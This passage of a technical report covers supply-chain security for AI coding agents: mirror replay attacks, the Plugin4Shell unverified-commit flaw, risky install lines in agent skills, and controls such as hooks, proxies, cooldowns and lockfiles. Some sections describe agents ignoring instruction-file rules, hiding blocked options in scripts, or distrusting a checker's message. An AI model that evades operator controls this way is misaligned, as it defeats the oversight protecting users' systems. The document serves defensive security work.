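| Only a complete old list | Under 500 |
| Only a current signed list | 0 |

(The first figure is calculated from the statement that mixing dates cut the maximum by about a factor of four.) The middle two rows are rough estimates. The researchers picked the vulnerable versions at random, which pushes the estimates down, since an attacker would look for holes in popular packages and reach more people. But most package managers won't replace an installed program with an older one, and the researchers couldn't tell new installs from updates in the traffic records, which pushes the estimates up.

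Debian and Ubuntu published security fixes from a server of their own, so a dishonest mirror couldn't hide them while that server was reachable. This defence failed if the server went down, because apt skipped it and treated the mirror's old packages as the newest available. Popular tools for finding a faster mirror also removed the security server from apt's settings. An agent that rewrites apt's source file to get around a slow mirror could easily make the same mistake.

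These results describe the software of 2008. *Package managers still vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) found that most major package managers had begun to fix the problems, though some of the most popular still left users exposed. In a Debian mailing-list reply (*Re*, 2010), a participant argued that only the attack involving security updates was viable against Debian. Apt now rejects expired lists by default, and if a repository sets no expiry date, the user can impose a maximum age with `Valid-Until-Max`.

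The general theory is in The Update Framework (TUF), a design for update systems that Cappos helped to create. According to The Update Framework's *Security*, trust should expire unless someone renews it, and each party should be able to approve only certain files. In simplified form, a client accepts a new list if

s ≥ k, v ≥ v₀ and t < e

Here *s* is the number of valid signatures from authorised keys, and *k* is the number required. The new list's version number is *v*, and *v₀* is the version number of the last list the client accepted. The current time is *t*, and *e* is when the new list expires. If *k* is greater than one, a thief needs more than one key to forge a list. Rejecting lower version numbers stops a replay, and the expiry time limits a freeze. If the operator signs lists that last seven days, a mirror can hide a new release for at most seven days.

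A new container has never accepted a list, so it has no *v₀*, and a mirror can give it any list that hasn't expired. Agents often work in new containers, so the expiry date matters more for them than for a long-lived server. Under TUF, a client should also recognise when it may be missing updates. Apt falls short of that, at least for a script that reads only the exit code, because it typically reports success after failing to reach a repository.

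### Threats and checks compared

The table assumes that the client enforces each check, that the attacker has no signing key unless the attacker is the publisher, and that someone recorded the hash from a genuine file.

| Threat | Encrypted connection | Repository signature | Recorded hash | Provenance attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception on the network | Stops it | Stops altered files | Stops altered files | Stops altered files |
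| Dishonest mirror | No help | Stops altered files | Stops altered files | Stops altered files |
| Mirror replaying an old list | No help | Helps if the list expires | Fixes the version but hides no less | No help |
| Domain takeover | No help | Protects machines with the old key | Protects recorded files | Helps if the client expects the vendor's repository |
| Malicious publisher | No help | No help | Keeps out later releases | Shows where the code came from |

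An interceptor who can't present a valid certificate can't impersonate the server. If the connection isn't encrypted, checking a signature, hash or attestation would still expose a changed package. But the interceptor could send an old release that passes a signature or attestation check, because old releases are genuine too. Checking against a recorded hash prevents this, since the hash matches only one particular file.

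Encryption doesn't protect against a malicious mirror, because the mirror is the other end of the connection and has a valid certificate for its own name. Signature and hash checks still work because the mirror can't forge the vendor's signature or make a different file match the recorded hash.

A replayed package list passes the signature check until it expires, and the old packages on it may have valid attestations. A lockfile specifies the version, so the mirror can't change it. But the lockfile doesn't show whether a security fix exists, so it doesn't counter the attacker's aim of keeping the user on old software.

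After a domain takeover, the new owner can get a certificate within minutes. A key or hash protects machines and projects that had it before the takeover, but nothing protects a first install that takes both the key and the packages from the domain. An attestation helps only a client that learned from elsewhere which code repository to expect, because the new owner can set up a different repository and produce a truthful attestation for it.

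A malicious publisher passes almost every check, because it controls the signature, the certificate and the build. A hash recorded in a lockfile blocks a later harmful release until someone updates the lockfile, but it doesn't help if the recorded release was already harmful. An investigator can use an attestation to find the source code a package was built from, but this only helps if the back door is in the source. The packages in the llms.txt experiment fall into this category. They came from the real registries under names the researchers had registered, so the connection and the hashes were valid.

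### A pin that nobody compared

Plugins for coding agents have a safeguard like a lockfile. A marketplace reviews a plugin's code at one *commit* (a saved state of a Git repository) and records that commit's hash. The agent is then supposed to install exactly that code, whatever the owner does later.

In September 2026, the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the recorded commit of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the request return different code. The agent then installed that code with the user's permissions and without any action by the user, while the plugin still appeared to be at the reviewed commit.

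The remedy is a short check after the download, in which the agent compares the commit on disk with the recorded one and stops if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. Marketplaces couldn't fix the flaw themselves, because the agent turns the recorded hash into files.

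AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for plugins, and its figure of millions of affected agents counts installations of vulnerable programs, not attacks. An attacker also needed control of a plugin's repository. That may be easier to get than it seems, since AIR reports in the same article that repository takeovers had affected 925 agent skills used by 134,000 agents. The episode qualifies the "recorded hash" column above. Reviewed plugins had a correct hash on record, but it didn't protect the users who chose them because their agent didn't compare it with the files.

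Some plugin components can't have a fixed hash. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin may name a remote server whose tools the model calls. The operator can change what the server returns without altering the plugin, so there is no new commit to review. A build step that refers to a project's main branch has a similar weakness, because it runs whatever the branch contains at the time.

### Install instructions and lockfiles in agent skills

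Agents also read install instructions that bypass the checks. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills in a March 2026 copy of ClawHub. They searched each skill's installer and `SKILL.md` (the agent's instruction file) for twelve patterns, such as piping a download into a shell or disabling certificate checks. They then reviewed matches by hand to estimate how many were real instructions.

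| Where the instruction appears | Skills with a match | Estimated skills with a real instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Installer script | 102 | 40 |
| Installation section of `SKILL.md` | 707 | 266 |
| Anywhere in `SKILL.md` | 3,440 | 910 |

About 1.9% of skills contain a risky instruction in `SKILL.md`, the file the agent reads, nearly 23 times as many as have one in an installer. Agent programs don't run the installer automatically, but the model reads `SKILL.md` whenever it uses the skill. A security scan that covers only installers would miss most of these instructions. Flagging every match would mostly raise false alarms. The pattern for exposing a secret in the environment produced 2,232 of the 3,440 matches, largely from security warnings and placeholders.

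The patterns behind the 910 figure include ordinary installs with administrator rights and installs from Git, so it isn't a count of skipped checks. More directly, 445 skills contain instructions to pipe a downloaded script into a shell, though a command runs only if the model issues it.

Many skills also lack a lockfile, which records the hashes needed to check packages. Of the 4,259 skills with npm dependencies, 2,966 (69.6%) had none, whereas earlier research found lockfiles in more than 90% of mainstream npm projects. ClawHub's own lockfile stores no hashes, so it can't replace the missing ones.

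A lockfile would have pinned the versions users received, and hashes would have verified them, but neither would have kept out vulnerable versions. About half of the skills whose dependencies the researchers could resolve used at least one version with a known vulnerability, and in 78.3% of those skills, a vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. The danger is smaller than these figures suggest, because the agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 affected skills.

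Flaws in the skills' own code were fewer but easier to exploit. Li and colleagues confirmed that 315 skills could run text supplied by the agent as a command. They tried to exploit 22 of these flaws in a sandbox and succeeded with 21. Nothing suggests that the skills' developers meant harm, and their files would have passed every check in the table.

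## Controls on where agents may install from

A company can intervene in an agent's install at four points: before the agent writes the command, when it runs the command, when the request crosses the network, and after the files arrive. The early controls take little effort and can steer the agent towards a good source, but several work only if the model follows them. A network rule applies whatever the model does. Controls that act after the install are too late to stop an install script, though they can limit the damage.

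| Control | Failed install | Wrong version | Hostile code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Prevent some, if the address is current | Prevent some | Little help |
| Live lookup of names and versions | Catches missing names | Catches outdated versions | Helps only while the name is unclaimed |
| Approval by a person | No help | Helps if the request shows the version | Helps if the person spots the problem |
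| Fixed source settings | No help | Keep the resolver to the intended sources | Keep out strangers' sources |
| Proxy or private registry | Can keep copies of vanished packages | Can hide unwanted versions | Blocks unlisted sources and packages |
| Cooldown | Can cause one | Can delay a security fix | Stops attacks that others detect in time |
| Lockfile with hashes | Can cause one, if a file has vanished | Stops silent changes | Keeps out later releases |
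| Sandbox | No help | No help | Limits the damage |
| Install log | Shows the cause | Reveals it afterwards | Shows which machines to clean |

### Instructions and live lookups

The easiest control to add is a line in the agent's instruction file that names the company's registry. Agents usually follow such lines, so this should prevent many wrong guesses about where to install from, but nothing stops an agent from ignoring the line. The Open Source Security Foundation suggests a similar instruction, telling coding assistants to "prefer the latest stable release". Sharma and colleagues call this instruction weak because a prompt can't enforce it.

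Few projects seem to set formal limits in their agent configuration files. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 of these files from public GitHub projects. Fewer than 1% declared what the agent was allowed to do, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows. The 1% figure is uncertain because the automatic search found only 31 genuine declarations and could easily have missed limits written in ordinary prose. About 10% of the files were exact copies of files in unrelated projects, and 58% had never changed since someone added them, which suggests how an old registry address could survive in them.

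A live lookup queries the registry to check whether a package exists and which version is newest. It can detect releases published after the model was trained, which Chain-of-Confirmation cannot do because it relies on what the model learned in training.

The lookup has to happen every time, and some agent programs let users enforce this with a *hook*, a small program that runs at a fixed point, such as before every command, and can block what the agent is about to do. As of June 2026, Madatha lists such hooks for Claude Code and Cursor but no equivalent in the configuration of Codex or GitHub Copilot, and warns that these features change quickly.

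### YUL's check on versions

YUL, the checker that blocked stale versions in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, is a hook. It runs when an agent is about to write a dependency file or run a command that names a version. YUL extracts each dependency and looks up its latest stable release in the public registry. It then blocks the change if the agent has

- pinned an older release, such as `numpy==1.26.4` when 2.5.4 is out,
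- written a range that excludes the latest release, such as `pandas<3`, or
- named a package that doesn't exist.

In the first two cases, YUL returns a suggested version or range, and in the third, it returns an instruction to find a real package. The agent tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt too. A command without a version, such as `npm install react`, passes because it fetches the latest release anyway.

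To test YUL, the researchers repeated their 60 tasks on both agents with the hook installed, bringing the total to 720 runs. In the table, "corrected" means YUL rejected a stale version and the agent then ended up with the latest one.

| Package system | Opus 5.5: stale without YUL | Opus 5.5: corrected with YUL | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: stale without YUL | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: corrected with YUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
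| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 19 of 30 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 23 | 1 of 1 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | – | 0 of 8 | – |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | – | 0 of 23 | – |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 39 of 42 (93%) | 54 of 139 (39%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

More than half of the stale runs with YUL came from GitHub Actions. In the remaining runs, the agents corrected 35 of 38 stale choices (92%), so the result doesn't depend on GitHub Actions.

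Five runs ended with outdated dependencies. In two, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as untrustworthy. In another, Opus kept an older version for compatibility. In the other two, Opus declared the dependency in a part of Rust's configuration file that YUL doesn't read. YUL could be changed to read that part, but some Python projects build their dependency list by running code, and no checker can cover every way of doing that.

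Sharma and colleagues also asked Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without checking the registry. The agent complied, but YUL blocked the edit. This is a single trial, but it shows how a hook can enforce a check that the user's prompt told the agent to skip.

The test measured whether an agent ended on the latest release, not whether the program worked with it. Compatibility matters more in an existing project, where a new major version can break other code. YUL also reads the version range the agent declares, but the resolver decides what to install, so a range that allows the latest release can still produce an older one.

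A more serious drawback of YUL's rule is that the latest release may be malicious. If an attacker takes over a popular package and publishes a new version, YUL will reject the previous, safe version and direct the agent to install the attacker's. YUL can also conflict with a proxy that hides new releases, because YUL blocks the older version and the proxy blocks the newer one. A safer rule would require the newest release that has passed a waiting period and would take its list of versions from the proxy.

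### Approval and fixed settings at the command

Other hooks check the install command itself. Bagmar and Saraf, whose work Sharma and colleagues describe, built one that blocks a `pip install` if the package is misspelled, nonexistent, from an untrusted source or known to be vulnerable. It caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios. Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain instead compare packages with a database of known malware, so they can miss a malicious package that nobody has reported yet.

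The agent program can also ask a person before it runs a command. The most authoritative advice on this is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance recommends that operators

- keep a trusted registry of third-party components,
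- restrict agents to approved tools and versions,
- require human approval for actions where a mistake would be costly, and
- decide themselves when approval is needed, without leaving that to the agent.

The guidance also says that agents should stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, and should not be able to change their own privileges. Most of the guidance concerns the components of an agent system, such as its tools and plugins, and it has no specific rules for packages that an agent installs in a user's project. Applying it to those packages is a reasonable extension, since it lists agents loading new packages as a risk.

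Approval works badly if requests come too often. Bloom Security's monthly figures for agent installs imply roughly 3 to 17 requests per working day if every package needs approval. A developer who has approved the last fifty without finding a problem will probably approve the next one without reading it. None of the studies described here measures how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason to require approval for fewer actions. Routine installs from an approved source could proceed without it, while a new source, a new publisher or a disabled check would need a person's consent. The request should show the address and the publisher, because a person who sees only "install dependencies?" doesn't have enough information to judge the install.

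Operators can also fix the package sources in advance. This works fairly well for apt, because only an administrator can edit its source files. An agent that needs to install packages could use a small helper program that accepts only a package name and version. Giving the agent unrestricted `sudo apt-get` would let it bypass this control, because apt's command-line options can select other source files.

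A protected configuration file is much less effective for pip, since any user can override it with a command-line option. A hook can block commands that contain `--index-url`, but an agent can put the same option in a script and run the script. npm has the same weakness.

Package managers are fixing a related problem, in which a project's own files redirect installs. According to *package manager trends* (2026), pnpm has gradually stopped project settings from redirecting the user's credentials or changing how pnpm updates itself. This protects users from a hostile project, but not from an agent that edits the user's own settings.

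### A proxy as the only way out

Because agents can get around local settings, the strongest control is on the network. The operator sets up a proxy or private registry and blocks direct connections to every other package source. If an agent recalls a vendor's expired domain and tries to install from it, the connection fails, even if a stranger now owns the domain and serves a working install script there.

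Thinkst, a security company, describes its free tool of this kind in *Introducing Package Proxy* (2026). The proxy runs on Cloudflare's servers and handles requests from npm, pip, uv and Rust's cargo. When a package manager looks up a package, the proxy checks that the release is at least ten days old and not on a list of blocked packages. For npm and PyPI, it also checks how the publisher uploaded the release. If a package normally comes from an automated build but a release doesn't, the proxy refuses that release, however old it is.

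Thinkst credits these checks with protecting it from several recent attacks, including ones on TanStack and Bitwarden packages. The age rule would have blocked the compromised releases, but a company can also avoid an attack because nobody there requested the package.

If a package fails a check, Package Proxy answers with a 404. This is simple and works with every package manager, but it misleads an agent, which sees the same error it would get for an invented name or a dead repository and may respond in the same way. Ideally it would ask for an older version, but it could also try a similar name, clone the project from GitHub or point pip directly at PyPI. Thinkst's account covers pointing computers at the proxy but doesn't mention blocking the public registries. Without a firewall rule, installing directly from PyPI would succeed.

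The package manager might bypass the proxy by itself. Thinkst's sample settings for a single uv project add the proxy but don't make it the default index, so PyPI remains the last resort. uv tries the next index after a 404, so if the proxy returns one for a whole package, uv would fetch that package from PyPI.

No study has tested how agents react to these replies. The closest evidence is from YUL, whose messages stated the problem and usually a fix. They led to the right version in 91 of 96 cases. DeepSeek's suspicions show that a message should also identify its sender. So if the package manager passes the proxy's message on to the agent, the proxy would probably do better to refuse the request openly and give a reason, such as "this release is four days old; use 3.4.0".

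The registry vendor JFrog combines steering with enforcement in Agent Package Resolution, a feature that its *Coding Agents Just Reopened Your Software Supply Chain Blind Spot* presents as a preview. The feature gives Claude Code or Cursor the address of the customer's registry at the start of each session. A setup command also writes that address into the package managers' settings, which covers installs that a script starts. The registry then applies the customer's rules to every request it receives. An agent that connects directly to PyPI bypasses these rules, although JFrog writes that an agent that ignores the steering still meets them. JFrog's *Introducing Package Traffic Controller* describes another product that addresses this gap by rerouting package requests on the network, as a safety net for computers with the wrong settings. JFrog gives no test results for either product.

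How much the proxy should allow is disputed. Thinkst runs a stricter version internally, which blocks every npm package until a developer asks for it. This protects strongly against invented and newly claimed names, because an attacker has to get past a person as well as register the name. It also delays legitimate work, particularly for agents, which may need a dozen small packages that nobody has requested before. An agent that can't install a library might copy its source code into the project, where update tools won't find it. A looser list can allow too much. Allowing all of `github.com`, for example, includes any repository that a stranger created yesterday under a name models tend to invent.

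Blocking addresses can also make apt install the wrong version, as in the earlier Node.js example. An operator who blocks unknown sources should therefore set apt to treat a failed update as an error.

### Waiting before installing new releases

The proxy's ten-day rule is a *cooldown*, the most popular new defence of the past year. William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten well-known supply-chain attacks. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of them had a window of opportunity under a week. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* estimates that even a one-day wait would have stopped the malicious versions in the 2026 attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript package.

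These were prominent attacks on popular packages, which people notice quickly. Obscure malicious packages can stay up much longer. A 2020 study cited in *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) found that malicious packages remained available for 209 days on average. A cooldown therefore works well against a hijacked update of a well-known package but poorly against slopsquatting, because the attacker can register the name and wait out the cooldown.

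A cooldown also delays security fixes. Willison (2025) calls this the one argument against it, since attackers can exploit a known flaw while the fix is delayed, and recommends watching for security advisories. Tools increasingly do this automatically. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for proposing dependency updates, exempts security updates from its cooldown, and Elixir's package manager Hex lifts the wait if the installed version has a published advisory. Package Proxy lets npm's `audit` command access the newest releases. These exemptions answer most of the objection, but a fix released without an advisory still has to wait.

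*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises a different objection, that people who wait rely on others to install the malicious release first and suffer for it. LWN reports that several people share this complaint. It isn't decisive, because security companies also discover attacks by automatically installing and scanning new packages, and they don't need to wait. The essay proposes separating publishing from distribution, so that a new release doesn't reach everyone at once. Debian already works much like this. A new upload enters its unstable branch first and moves to the testing branch after two to ten days.

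Adoption was slow while cooldowns were optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot (9%) adopted a cooldown in the ten months to April 2026. The most common choice was seven days. Of the 75 adoptions with security as the only known motive, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool, which suggests that many developers add a cooldown only when a tool prompts them. In August, Dependabot made a three-day cooldown the default.

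Dependabot's setting doesn't apply when an agent runs `npm install`. The operator needs either a proxy or the package manager's own setting, which in npm is `min-release-age=7`. npm, pnpm, uv, pip and several others now have such a setting, but Go, PHP's Composer and conda don't. An old version of a package manager may also ignore the setting without a warning. *package manager trends* reports that this happened with an old copy of pnpm in the attack on the build tool Nx. The npm 9.2.0 that Ubuntu supplied in the Node.js example would have the same problem, since npm added the setting in version 11.10.0. A proxy avoids this because it applies one rule to every client.

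### Pins and lockfiles

A cooldown delays changes, whereas a pin blocks them until someone edits the pin. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that the security company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026, using an agent skill with a harmless script that named a dependency without a version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because nothing malicious existed yet. Once an attacker published a malicious release of the dependency, the unchanged script would install it on its next run. A pin or a lockfile would have prevented this with very little effort.

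He et al. simulated a year of updates for a large sample of npm packages and GitHub projects to measure how pinning causes projects to miss security fixes. Pinning every direct dependency raised the average number of vulnerable dependencies from 2.13 to 2.70 and the number of outdated ones from 5.96 to 8.78.

It also did surprisingly little to keep out malicious updates. The researchers counted the dependencies that could still change by themselves, which is a measure of exposure and not of actual attacks. Most of a project's dependencies are indirect, and their version rules belong to other people. In the researchers' model, pinning changes the logarithm of that count by

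−0.519 + 0.084 × ln *n*

where *n* is the total number of dependencies. For a project with 50 dependencies, that means about 17% fewer that can change. The benefit falls to zero at

*n* = e^(0.519/0.084) ≈ 480

(the paper gives 498, presumably from unrounded figures), and with 1,000 dependencies, pinning increases the count by about 6%, because npm can install several versions of the same package. If a project pins a library to 1.2.0 while another dependency needs at least 1.5, npm installs both copies, and each may bring further dependencies that nobody has pinned. About a quarter of the GitHub projects in the sample were large enough for pinning to increase the count.

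Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025), in *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, compared version rules in 163,207 packages from npm, PyPI and Cargo. Dependencies were least likely to become outdated if the rule accepted every new release, and least likely to become vulnerable if it accepted new features and fixes but no new major version, as `^1.2.0` does. The second kind of rule was also the most common among vulnerable dependencies, probably because npm writes it by default, which makes it widely used.

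Both studies agree that pinning leaves old flaws in place, but their recommendations differ. Rahman and colleagues advise developers to combine a flexible version rule with a lockfile. The study by He and colleagues proposes that a few important packages pin and review their dependencies on everyone's behalf. In its simulation, having 100 well-chosen packages do this reduced the average spread of a malicious update by 30%, or by about 75% if npm let packages pass their whole set of pins on to their users.

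Using a lockfile is the practical recommendation for someone who runs an agent. It fixes the versions of indirect dependencies as well as direct ones, including any duplicate copies npm installs. The protection lasts only until the agent regenerates the file. Operators can have agents use `npm ci`, which installs exactly what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project. An update bot can then propose newer versions separately.

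Hashes make the lockfile stronger, and pnpm now rejects lockfile entries that lack one. PyPI has closed a related gap by refusing new files for releases more than fourteen days old, so an attacker who takes over an account can't add a doctored file to an old version that many projects have pinned.

### Review, sandboxes and logs

After an install, a reviewer can compare the new lockfile with the old one. The clearest warning signs are a package from a different address, an unfamiliar name, or a different hash for the same version. A reviewer can easily miss these in a file with thousands of lines, so a program should flag them first. Review can keep a bad package out of the shared project, but the package may already have run on the machine where the agent installed it.

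A sandbox limits what code from a malicious package can reach. The agent installs and tests software in a container that holds no passwords, access tokens or private files and can connect only to the proxy. A malicious install script then has little to steal and nowhere to send it. This protection ends when the project leaves the container, because the same package will run on the company's servers unless someone removes it first.

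A log of installs helps most after an attack becomes public. Thinkst's proxy records who installed which version, so the company can find the machines with the bad release in a single query instead of searching every computer. The log misses anything that bypassed the proxy. The agent also shouldn't be able to alter the log, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs.

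### One install under these controls

Suppose a developer asks an agent to connect a Python program to `exampledb`. The agent works in a container that has no credentials and can reach only the company's proxy. The proxy hides releases less than ten days old and flags packages that are new to the company for a person to review.

The agent remembers an old guide and runs

`pip install --extra-index-url https://pypi.exampledb.dev/simple exampledb-client`

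The vendor has since moved the package to PyPI, and a stranger has bought the old domain. A hook detects the unapproved address and blocks the command, with a message citing the company's rule and instructing the agent to request the package by name. If the agent had hidden the address in a script, the network would have blocked the connection instead.

Suppose an agent runs `pip install exampledb-client` through a company's package proxy. Nobody at the company has used this package before, so the proxy holds the request and sends a reviewer the package's name, publisher, first release date and code repository. The reviewer opens the vendor's website from a link in the company's purchase records, finds the same package name there and approves the package. Later releases won't need another approval.

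The newest release, 3.4.1, is four days old, so the proxy offers 3.4.0. The version check uses the proxy's list and accepts 3.4.0. Pip installs the package, the project's tests pass, and the agent adds the version and its hash to the lockfile. In the review, the developer sees three new entries, one for the client and two for its dependencies, all from the proxy's address.

Two days later, the vendor publishes an advisory saying that 3.4.0 has a serious flaw, which 3.4.1 fixes. The operator exempts only 3.4.1 from the cooldown, the update bot proposes it, and the log shows which other projects need the same change.

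The approval was the weakest step. If the person had clicked "yes" without looking, a stranger's package with a similar name could have passed every later check, as long as it was more than ten days old and nobody had reported it. The container would still have kept the package away from the developer's credentials until someone deployed the program.
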